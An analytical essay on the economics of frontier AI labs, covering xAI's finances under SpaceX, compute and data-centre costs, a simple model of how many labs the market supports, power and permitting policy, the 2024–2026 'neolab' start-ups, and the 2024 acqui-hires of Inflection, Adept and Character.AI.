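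xAI's losses grew from $1.56 billion in 2024 to $6.4 billion in 2025, according to daily.dev, and it had to pay for new data centres on top. The AI division in SpaceX's accounts, which also includes the social network X, made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Musk met these costs partly by combining his companies. xAI bought X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). X gave xAI access to about 350 million posts a day. SpaceX had Starlink, a satellite-internet business that made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. That was about a third of what the AI division invested that year, so SpaceX still needed outside money. It raised $86 billion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the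 books*.

SpaceX has since begun renting computing power to its competitors. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, The Decoder reported. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* puts its AI division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $7.6 billion, most of it from renting capacity to companies such as Anthropic and Google. The division made a profit of $431 million that quarter, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion*.

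The rent makes it easier for SpaceX to keep paying for Grok, but it also gives the company a reason to stop trying to win with Grok. Its own researchers can't use the chips it leases to Anthropic. By the end of September, SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, up from 0.6 a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Because that total includes the leased chips, it is a poor measure of how much xAI has for training.

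### The parts of the fixed cost

Chips and the buildings that house them are the largest part of the cost of entry. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Anthropic's borrowing suggests a similar price. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt for just over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, which together come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Writing off $38 billion over five years and adding the running costs gives a lab an annual cost of about $8.5 billion per gigawatt before interest.

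Electricity is a small part of that bill. A gigawatt of continuous power at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.5 billion a year. Labs worry about power because a new connection can take years, and chips lose value while they sit idle.

Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three labs, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the periods differ in length.

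| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Anthropic's accounts later showed that the press reports were about right. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives the company's 2025 compute and infrastructure spending as $7.3 billion, against $6.8 billion in the table.

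Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab that budgets only for the final run will therefore underestimate its costs, probably by more than half. None of the three breakdowns lists data separately, though data can be expensive. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

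Following the leaders is much cheaper than competing with them. Z.ai was spending about $370 million a year on research compute, an eleventh of Anthropic's total, and in December 2025 its best model was about nine months behind the best overall. Followers can read the leaders' papers, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have found cheaper ways to train. The fixed cost of entry therefore depends heavily on how one defines a frontier lab.

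Costs at the frontier have risen quickly. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it had reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending has grown fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. A start-up that raises enough to match the leaders' spending when it is founded will be far short by the time its cluster is running.

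### Could only five companies afford 2026?

*Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that only five companies aiming to build human-level AI had enough compute to train frontier models: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It predicted that no others would join them in 2026, and expressed certainty only about Google and OpenAI.

The argument started from the price of a frontier training system. In 2024, such a system had 100,000 H100s and cost $5 billion to $7 billion. In 2025, it had 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips and cost $7 billion to $11 billion. The essay's standard for 2026 was OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which had 400,000 chips, a gigawatt of power and a price of $35 billion to $45 billion. The buildings would take at least nine months and the chips another two or three, so a company had to raise the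 money in 2025. According to the essay, xAI probably could not raise the $30 billion to $35 billion it needed by then.

The essay also argued that owning many chips was no longer enough. Labs now train models to reason by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding correct answers, and the models have to write out each attempt. A large model writes slowly unless it fits into one group of chips with very fast connections between them. H100s come in groups of eight, which are too small for many frontier models, while the GB200 system links 72 chips. So a newcomer with a warehouse of older chips would have been worse off than its total compute suggested.

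The prediction about compute has been largely accurate. Epoch AI names the same five labs as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. This is limited confirmation, because Epoch AI estimated compute use for only those five, and a large Chinese company such as ByteDance might have had more compute than xAI. But apart from xAI, no start-up founded since 2023 seems to have had nearly as much compute as the five labs.

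xAI missed the essay's deadline and still got its gigawatt. It announced $10 billion of investment and loans in mid-2025 and another $20 billion in January 2026, then joined SpaceX a month later. By June, SpaceX reported about one gigawatt at its two Colossus sites. The essay had treated xAI as a start-up that needed to persuade investors, and so it underestimated an owner who could attach the lab to a larger company.

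Anthropic found the money too, even though it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investment funds and banks to buy the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google similarly backs the loans for the buildings.

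Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. A little of that gap exists because the guaranteed lenders also get repaid first. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it doesn't follow for a new lab, which has no comparable revenue to pay for a five-year lease and gives a chip supplier less reason to guarantee its debts.

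The list of five was a less accurate guide to who would build good models. In June 2026, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored closer to the best model than xAI did. Compute on the scale of 2026 was evidently necessary for the top score, since no lab outside the five has held it, but xAI, with a gigawatt, still fell behind companies with far less.

### How many labs can the market support?

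Economists have a simple way to connect the cost of entry with the number of firms. Suppose that customers spend a fixed total, S, on AI models each year, and that N identical labs sell the same product. Each lab decides how much to supply, taking the others' output as given. When a lab supplies more, it lowers the price of everything it sells, and this hurts it more if it has a large share of the market. Large labs therefore hold back, which keeps the price up. In equilibrium, the share of the price that remains after running costs equals each lab's share of the market, 1/N. Each lab collects S/N in revenue and keeps 1/N of it:

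yearly profit per lab, before fixed costs = S/N × 1/N = S/N²

Labs keep entering as long as this profit exceeds the yearly fixed cost, F. They stop when the two are equal:

S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F)

In a market of $100 billion a year where each lab has a fixed cost of $4 billion, the formula gives √25, or five labs, each of which earns $4 billion before fixed costs and breaks even. If the market and the fixed cost both triple, there are still five. If the market triples but the fixed cost rises tenfold, to $40 billion, the formula gives √7.5, or about 2.7. The market then supports only two labs, because three would earn about $33 billion each before fixed costs.

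The number of labs the market can support grows with the square root of the market's size. The market must quadruple to make room for twice as many labs, because each new lab lowers prices as well as taking customers. Even a fast-growing market can lose labs if the cost of competing grows faster than sales.

With real figures, the answer is about two or three companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. The two add up to a market of about $107 billion a year, and including China's six leading AI firms would raise that by only about a tenth.

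A low estimate of the fixed cost is $11.4 billion a year, which covers one gigawatt for research and training, plus staff and other costs at Anthropic's 2025 level. The formula then gives 3.1 labs. A higher estimate is $20 billion, assuming Anthropic spends half of its $40 billion a year on research and training, about the same share as OpenAI in 2025. That lowers the number to 2.3. For 2025, the formula gives 1.6 labs, using a market of about $18 billion and the $7 billion Anthropic spent on research compute, staff and other costs. On these rough numbers, the market has grown about sixfold since 2025, while the fixed cost has grown less than threefold.

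Four labs passed the seven-point capability test in June 2026, and five had frontier compute, so more were competing than could break even under the formula. Its most important omission is investors who fund losses. Anthropic was more than five years old and had raised $141.1 billion when it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Investors were paying for a chance at a much larger market later, which a single-year model can't capture. Google and Meta fund their labs from advertising, and SpaceX had income from Starlink.

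If outsiders pay a share s of every lab's fixed cost F, each lab has to earn only (1 − s)F, and the number of labs becomes √(S/((1 − s)F)). The number doubles when outsiders pay three-quarters of the fixed cost. In the last example above, it would rise from 2.7 to 5.5, and it would fall back to 2.7 if investors stopped paying.

The formula also treats F as a given, although labs choose how much to spend. In the 1990s, the economist John Sutton studied industries where firms compete by spending on research or advertising. He found that a larger market often leads firms to spend more without supporting more firms. This describes frontier AI well, since Anthropic raised its spending to $40 billion a year because OpenAI and Google were spending too, not because the price of a fixed product went up.

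Labs also differ in skill and products. A company that is better at writing software can charge more for it, which leaves room for specialists. A lab that rents its compute, as the start-up Reflection AI does from SpaceX, can turn part of the fixed cost into a monthly bill that it can stop paying. All three simplifications make the formula a poor forecast of exactly how many labs can support themselves. It is more useful for predicting whether that number will rise or fall, which depends on whether revenue grows faster than the cost of staying competitive.

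### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, such as a city's water supply. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable AI models would tend toward natural monopoly. Training a model costs a lot and serving each additional customer costs little, so a company's average cost per customer falls as it grows. They expected the first company to market to have an advantage, and newcomers to struggle to get enough chips, data and skilled staff. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which are cheap to train and many of which are open.

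They expected one producer or a small number of them. They wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to new firms, and regulators to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for quality, safety and equal access.

Fixed costs have been high and competition behind the frontier strong, much as Vipra and Korinek described. They listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the three leading developers in mid-2023, and these are still the only companies to have held the top score on the ECI. They also warned about links between model developers and their suppliers. Google now invests in Anthropic, sells it chips, guarantees its landlord's rent and competes with it.

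But no company has come close to a monopoly, and a lead at the top of the index has typically lasted only weeks. Being first did not protect OpenAI's share of revenue either. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in 2023, but by late 2026 Anthropic's sales appear to have been larger, although the two companies may count sales through cloud partners differently.

One reason is that serving customers has proved expensive. Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on it in 2025, so a lab with twice as many customers also needs far more chips to serve them. This weakens the cost advantage of size, but a larger company still spreads its research costs over more sales. The more important reason is probably that investors have been willing to pay for the same kind of research at five labs at once. Vipra and Korinek may have been right that a single developer would be cheaper, but the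 market has not been under pressure to save money.

That pressure could come, and the incumbents would be better prepared for it. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026. In November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion. A new lab would have to raise money in the same market without Anthropic's revenue.

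### Power and permits

Governments have little influence over the price of chips but a lot over how soon a lab can switch them on. American electricity generation hardly grew between 2008 and 2023, and SpaceX's prospectus puts its growth since then at less than 3% a year. A site that already has a large grid connection and permits is therefore worth much more than empty land. Any rule that makes such sites easier or harder to obtain changes the cost of entry.

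xAI got around the shortage in Memphis with gas turbines. The local grid could not supply Colossus at first, so the company brought in portable generators and ran them without air-pollution permits. It relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in place for less than a year. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, counted 35 turbines from the air. The county health department approved permits for 15 that July. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and people in nearby neighbourhoods in south Memphis bore that cost.

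The lenient treatment helped xAI, a newcomer whose main advantage over older labs was speed. Without the turbines, it would have had to wait for grid power or start with a smaller cluster. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency made clear that portable turbines like these need permits, which protects neighbours but also denies the next entrant the same shortcut. xAI kept most of the benefit, because it had already trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, and in March Mississippi approved 41 turbines for its operations across the state line in Southaven.

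Federal policy has mostly tried to speed up data-centre construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and offer federal land for them. The order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or involve at least $500 million of investment. Any lab that hopes to reach the frontier would have projects that qualify, but so would Google, Meta and Amazon, which have more ready to submit. The order probably lowers costs for everyone and does little to change which companies succeed. Its effect is also limited because most data centres stand on private land, where states and local authorities issue most of the permits.

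Faster grid connections would help newcomers more, since firms with working sites need them less. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, to write standard rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. His proposal included faster processing for data centres that agree to use less power when it is short. A training run can pause and resume from a saved copy, so a new lab could accept that condition more easily than a company serving millions of customers.

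A Texas law of June 2025 sets stricter terms for new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for a connection study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere. The fee is trivial for a frontier lab, and it may help serious newcomers by clearing speculative projects out of the queue. But the law also favours incumbents, because large users that connect after the end of 2025 must let the grid operator cut off their power in an emergency, while those that connected earlier are exempt.

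The effect of a pause, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, depends on which projects it exempts. If it stops only new requests, existing data centres keep running and become more valuable, and companies with approved sites gain a lead over those without. A large developer can move work to another state more easily than a start-up that has put its money into one site. A short pause might still help newcomers if the state used it to remove speculative requests that were delaying real ones.

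A pause won't necessarily reduce the number of labs if the owners of connected sites rent them out. SpaceX already leases capacity to companies that compete with Grok, and a new lab that rents doesn't need its own permit. But when connections are scarce, the owners can charge more and choose their tenants, and a lab with Anthropic's revenue can outbid almost any newcomer.

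## The research start-ups of 2024 to 2026

People have kept founding labs despite the cost of reaching the frontier. Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into start-ups that plan to do research first and look for a product later. The press calls them neolabs, and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta run many of them. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded in two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Only slightly more than half had published any code, much of it for research demonstrations.

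Wider definitions give larger totals. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion. Leonis Capital, another venture investor, counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪科技). Leonis's list includes companies working on robots and on AI for science, most of which do not plan to compete with OpenAI.

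Even the largest of these totals is less than the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by mid-2026. The Economist's total of $23 billion would pay for about seven months of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at the company's latest rate of spending. But the newcomers are well funded by the standards of a few years ago. Safe Superintelligence, which has not released anything, has raised about $8 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised $5.3 billion when ChatGPT appeared, according to Radical Ventures.

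### Eight of the new labs

The table compares eight of the best-known start-ups. The scores are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Like the ECI, it combines several benchmarks into one number, but it uses a different scale. A dash means there is no public score.

| Start-up | Founders' former employers | Reported money | Compute | Stated method | Models and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
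| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | OpenAI | about $8bn | Nvidia systems, amount undisclosed | secret | – |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | at least 1 GW of Nvidia systems, from early 2027 | open models that customers can adapt | Inkling, about 25; Inkling 2 Small, 31 on a newer scale |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $2bn to $4.6bn | rented from SpaceX and Nebius | open models for coding and office tasks | Beam, 30 |
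| AMI Labs | Meta and universities | $1.0bn | undisclosed | models of the physical world | – |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1bn | Nvidia chips on Google Cloud | learning from experience, without human data | – |
| Discovery Loop | Google | $1.2bn | Google as cloud partner | automated experiments | – |
| Humans& | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | $0.5bn | undisclosed | AI that plans, remembers and works with people | – |
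| Flapping Airplanes | none; founders came from universities | $1.2bn | undisclosed | training with less data and compute | – |

Only Thinking Machines and Reflection have a score, and neither is close to the leaders. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts Beam at 30 points when the fifth-best model had 54.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. The company released its first large model, Inkling, 17 months later. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion per token, a common design called a mixture of experts. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens. That implies about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute (6 × active parameters × training tokens), so Inkling probably just passed the lower compute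 threshold. It ranked thirteenth of about a hundred models on performance.

Inkling was the best open-weights model from an American lab when it appeared, but it trailed the best Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to write some of Inkling's training examples. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* reported that the company plans to do without such help next time.

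The lab has since improved quickly. In November 2026 it launched Inkling 2 Small, which scored 18 points more than the earlier Inkling Small and matched a version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). It cost $1.18 per test task, against $7.77 for the Google model. Its score of 31 can't be compared directly with Inkling's or Beam's, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. Inkling Small scored 40 on the old version and 13 on the new one.

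Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024. The company released the weights of Beam, its first open model, in October 2026. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Beam scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, compared with 81.0 for Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The gap on a coding test was almost 30 points. Reflection says Beam needs only a third to a quarter of the computing power that GLM 5.2 uses to answer questions, though its formula leaves out several costs of serving a model. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) notes that the larger open model Meta had released the day before also trailed the top Chinese models.

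More chips would probably have helped. Beam's scores were still rising at the end of Reflection's four-week run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for success. The run used about 10,500 chips, roughly a tenth as many as a frontier system had in 2025.

### Which of them are aiming at the frontier

SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection are the start-ups most likely to increase the number of frontier labs, as usually measured. SSI's founder, Ilya Sutskever, wants the company to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks, before it sells anything. Thinking Machines has a more ordinary business. Its platform, Tinker, lets companies adapt a model to their own work, and the company could prosper without ever having one of the world's best models.

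AMI Labs and Ineffable are also pursuing very capable AI, but their methods may produce advances that language benchmarks don't measure. Yann LeCun, who had called large language models a dead end, founded AMI after leaving Meta in November 2025. AMI is developing world models, which predict how a physical environment will change and how an action will affect it. Observer reported that the first uses are likely to be in factories and hospitals. At Ineffable, David Silver wants systems to learn from their own trial and error, and compares human data to a fossil fuel.

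Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, announced it in August 2026 with three long-time colleagues. They want to automate the cycle in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, tests it and learns from the result, starting with AI research. FutureSearch expects the company mainly to coordinate other firms' models. If so, it will be a customer of the frontier labs rather than one of them. But Discovery Loop says its AI agents have run more than 5,000 automated cycles to improve its own models and equipment, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. A company that automates AI research could well end up training large models itself.

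Flapping Airplanes intends to sell its methods once they work, and other developers could build them into their own models. That would make it a supplier to frontier labs, and perhaps a useful one for newcomers that can't afford as many chips. Humans& has been clearer about the assistant it wants to build than about how it will train it.

Some companies build their AI models from another developer's model. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its model on Kimi K2.5. This is much cheaper than training from scratch, but the company then relies on another lab for the next big improvement.

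### Why investors pay before there is a product

Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, had no product idea and no traditional pitch deck when he sought money for Flapping Airplanes in late 2025. In January 2026 investors gave the company $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. It had 11 employees, one of them still in high school, so the valuation came to about $136 million per employee. That figure is less strange given that large technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire a single AI expert.

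Investors are paying partly for access to scarce people. More than 40 founders of neolabs came from DeepMind, by Radical Ventures' count. Leonis Capital compares the pricing of these companies to an auction of researchers, in which each well-known recruit or backer raises the price. Strong demand in one funding round can then justify a higher valuation in the next. Prices set this way can rise too high, because investors see what others will pay but learn very little about whether the research works.

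Biotechnology investors also fund years of research before there are any sales, but clinical trials give them regular checkpoints to revalue a company or stop funding it. Neolabs have no agreed equivalent, but a breakthrough in AI can reach paying customers within months, whereas a new drug must first go through years of trials.

Many investors also believe that current methods will stall. A large minority of leading researchers think that models such as ChatGPT and Claude will never match human intelligence, though the companies that make them disagree. Sutskever has said that AI is returning to an "age of research" after five years in which labs mostly made models bigger. If he is right, a small team with a good idea could overtake companies with far more chips. Investors in Flapping Airplanes could profit even if the leaders keep improving. According to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, the company's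 co-founder Asher Spector expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, so getting even 10% more out of each chip could be valuable.

A failed lab may still be worth buying for its staff, an outcome Radical Ventures considers more common than either triumph or collapse. Purchases can also reward specialized labs. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* gives the example of the software company SAP, which committed more than €1 billion in May 2026 to Prior Labs, a maker of models for data in tables. But most large companies that might buy a lab already have one or a close partner, and Radical warns that some deals return little money to investors. A lab absorbed by a larger company before it has a competitive model also never adds to the number of companies at the frontier.

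Nvidia has invested in seven of the eight companies in the table, all but Discovery Loop, and Radical Ventures ranks it as the most active investor in companies that build AI models. It has its own reason to invest, because much of the money can come back as chip sales. Compute usually accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending. If SSI spent all of Nvidia's $5 billion on Nvidia systems, Nvidia would get the full amount back as revenue and still own its SSI shares, though it would have to pay to make the chips.

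More labs also make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers, some of which design their own chips. Nvidia doesn't need to predict which lab will win, and it can afford to fund several competing ones. As in the earlier formula, this outside money lets more labs survive than their customers would support. But a change of strategy at Nvidia could then hurt many labs at once.

### Headline sums and rented chips

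The amounts in the headlines are often larger than what a lab can spend, partly because some are valuations. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion when it had raised only about $3 billion. Other amounts include reported rounds that may not have closed. FutureSearch's figure of $4.6 billion for Reflection includes a March 2026 round, but in October The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) still described only talks to raise $2.5 billion. Without that money, Reflection has raised little more than $2 billion.

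Large investors can also pay in instalments. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, with payments tied to each new gigawatt of Nvidia systems that OpenAI installed. Start-ups rarely publish such terms, so outsiders often can't tell how much of a round has arrived. Discovery Loop did announce, on 2 December 2026, that its seed round had closed. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) noted that Jeff Dean's announcement gave no valuation, product or release date.

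Some deals mix money with access to chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment in SSI, together with access to its new Vera Rubin systems, would increase SSI's compute tenfold, but didn't say how much it was investing. Press reports such as Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup* (2026) put the investment at $5 billion. SSI expects the increase within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Money that a lab must spend with one supplier is worth less than the same amount in cash, because the lab can't look for a cheaper chip or use the money to keep its staff.

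NVIDIA's agreement with Thinking Machines covers at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with the first due in early 2027. A typical data centre of that size costs $38 billion up front, 19 times what the start-up raised in its 2025 round. Thinking Machines will almost certainly have to rent the capacity or borrow against it, and the ongoing cost could force it to find far more revenue or investment.

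Reflection rents chips at Colossus II from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The rent comes to $1.8 billion a year, about an eighth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. With no other expenses, Reflection could pay this rent for about two and a half years if it really has raised $4.6 billion, or for little more than a year if it has raised $2 billion.

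The lease let Reflection train Beam without spending years securing a site and a power connection. But 90 days is less than the 100 days a large training run can take, and the landlord makes a competing model. Radical Ventures argues that guaranteed compute for several years is now scarcer than money, and that labs with it may outpace richer rivals. By that standard, Thinking Machines is better placed than Reflection, provided it can pay for the compute it has reserved.

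### When might they reach the frontier?

In August 2026 FutureSearch published forecasts for six of the eight labs. It counts a lab's model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. For a lab that releases nothing, press reports and independent experts would have to establish that the model is good enough. The figures below are medians, followed by ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile. "Never" means FutureSearch gives the lab at least a one-in-ten chance of never reaching the frontier.

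| Lab | First frontier model | Compute at end of 2028 (GW) | Money raised by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Apr 2031 (Nov 2027 to Jul 2039) | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5bn ($8bn to $34bn) |
| Reflection AI | Oct 2031 (Jun 2028 to never) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6bn ($3bn to $18bn) |
| Thinking Machines | Jan 2032 (Jul 2028 to Jun 2041) | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8bn ($2bn to $25bn) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Oct 2036 (Aug 2029 to never) | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5bn ($1.1bn to $15bn) |
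| Discovery Loop | Jan 2038 (Jun 2029 to never) | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5bn ($0.8bn to $30bn) |
| AMI Labs | Jun 2039 (Sep 2030 to never) | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6bn ($1bn to $9bn) |

The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three means little. The test is also strict: one company can hold several of the top five places, so a lab could come within a few points of the best model and still fail. For AMI and Ineffable, the dates partly reflect how long their kind of research would take to show up on an index built for language models.

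FutureSearch's median forecasts are that SSI and Thinking Machines will reach the frontier about seven years after their founding, and Reflection after seven and a half. OpenAI took about as long to produce GPT-4, but the last two entrants were much faster. Anthropic had the top score in a little over three years, and xAI matched OpenAI's o3 in two. A slower pace seems reasonable for companies with a fraction of the leaders' compute, though Anthropic and xAI also started far behind.

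FutureSearch's forecasts for Thinking Machines are hard to reconcile. At about $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, 0.9 gigawatts would cost $7.7 billion a year, nearly as much as FutureSearch expects the company to have raised in total. Thinking Machines would need substantial revenue or very generous credit from its suppliers. FutureSearch made the forecasts before Inkling 2 Small came out, and that model's progress is a reason to expect a somewhat earlier date.

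Keeping founders may be as hard as paying for chips. By August 2026, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders had left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and SSI lost its chief executive in 2025. SSI has about 50 employees, so one departure can take away a large share of what its investors paid for.

### A bet against superintelligence?

FutureSearch argues that anyone who backs these labs is betting against superintelligence, whether or not they realise it. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, their models will help design better models, which will speed up the research again. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would widen their lead over newcomers. FutureSearch expects AI to have superhuman abilities by about 2031, when even its favourites among the new labs would only just be reaching the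 frontier.

A newcomer can therefore win only if AI becomes enormously valuable but improves slowly enough for others to catch up, or if language models stall and a different method replaces them. FutureSearch considers this a narrow range of futures and points out that past predictions of a plateau have been wrong. Lilian Weng, one of the co-founders who left Thinking Machines, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

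The founders who think language models will stall accept part of this description. LeCun has said that these models won't lead to human-level AI, and if he is right, taking a slower route is no disadvantage. The description fits Discovery Loop badly, because its founders are themselves betting on automated research. They claim that each member of their 43-person team is already at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations they know, but they have published no supporting data. It is unclear why Discovery Loop's automation would improve faster than that of OpenAI or Anthropic, which have far more chips to run theirs on.

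Investors can back these labs without expecting most of them to reach the frontier. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's round and so has a financial interest in the argument, says that most neolabs will fail to reach it but that a single success could pay for a whole portfolio. It cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can succeed.

Suppose that one lab in 15 succeeds, that a successful lab is worth $100 billion and that the rest are worth nothing. The average lab is worth $6.7 billion. An investor who bought shares in 15 labs at Flapping Airplanes' first valuation of $1.5 billion would make a large profit, even after later funding rounds diluted the stake. At SSI's valuation of $32 billion, the investor would lose money at the same odds unless a successful lab was worth more than $480 billion.

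FutureSearch's objection is therefore much stronger against the most expensive labs than against the whole group. An investor can also own shares in both an older lab and a new one, as Alphabet does with Anthropic and Discovery Loop, and treat the new lab as insurance against being wrong about the older one. Not all venture investors accept these odds. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told The Wall Street Journal that the vast majority of neolabs would produce something only slightly better than what already exists, which would not be enough to matter.

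## Inflection, Adept and Character.AI: how labs disappear, and merger law

Like the neolabs, the older start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had well-known founders, plenty of money and plans to train their own large models. All three gave up those plans in 2024. In each case, a much larger company hired the founders, paid the start-up for a licence to its technology and left the rest of the business to carry on.

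### Three deals in 2024

| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Pi, a free chatbot | software agents for office work | chatbots that play characters |
| Money raised | about $1.5bn | about $0.4bn | about $0.2bn |
| Larger company | Microsoft, March | Amazon, June | Google, August |
| Reported payment | $650m | about $330m | about $2.7bn |
| Who moved | almost all staff, including two of the three founders | the chief executive, other founders and about two-thirds of the staff | both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
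| What stayed | Pi, the technology and a new business serving companies | a small team selling agents | the app and most of the staff |

The payment figures come from press reports because the companies did not publish their terms. ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI 'arrangements'* puts the Inflection payment at $650 million. The reports on Adept are the least detailed.

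Inflection had a capable model but few customers. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the company's internal documents for *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It found that the general abilities of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, were broadly comparable with those of many rivals, but that the company could not sustain or greatly increase its number of users. Because Pi was free and the plan to sell models to companies was at an early stage, Inflection had little income to put towards a larger model. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, said the company would no longer try to build the next generation of models.

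Adept gave a similar explanation, saying that building both general models and a product for companies would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI had far more users, about 20 million a month, but most of them paid nothing. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive", and the company turned to models that others had built.

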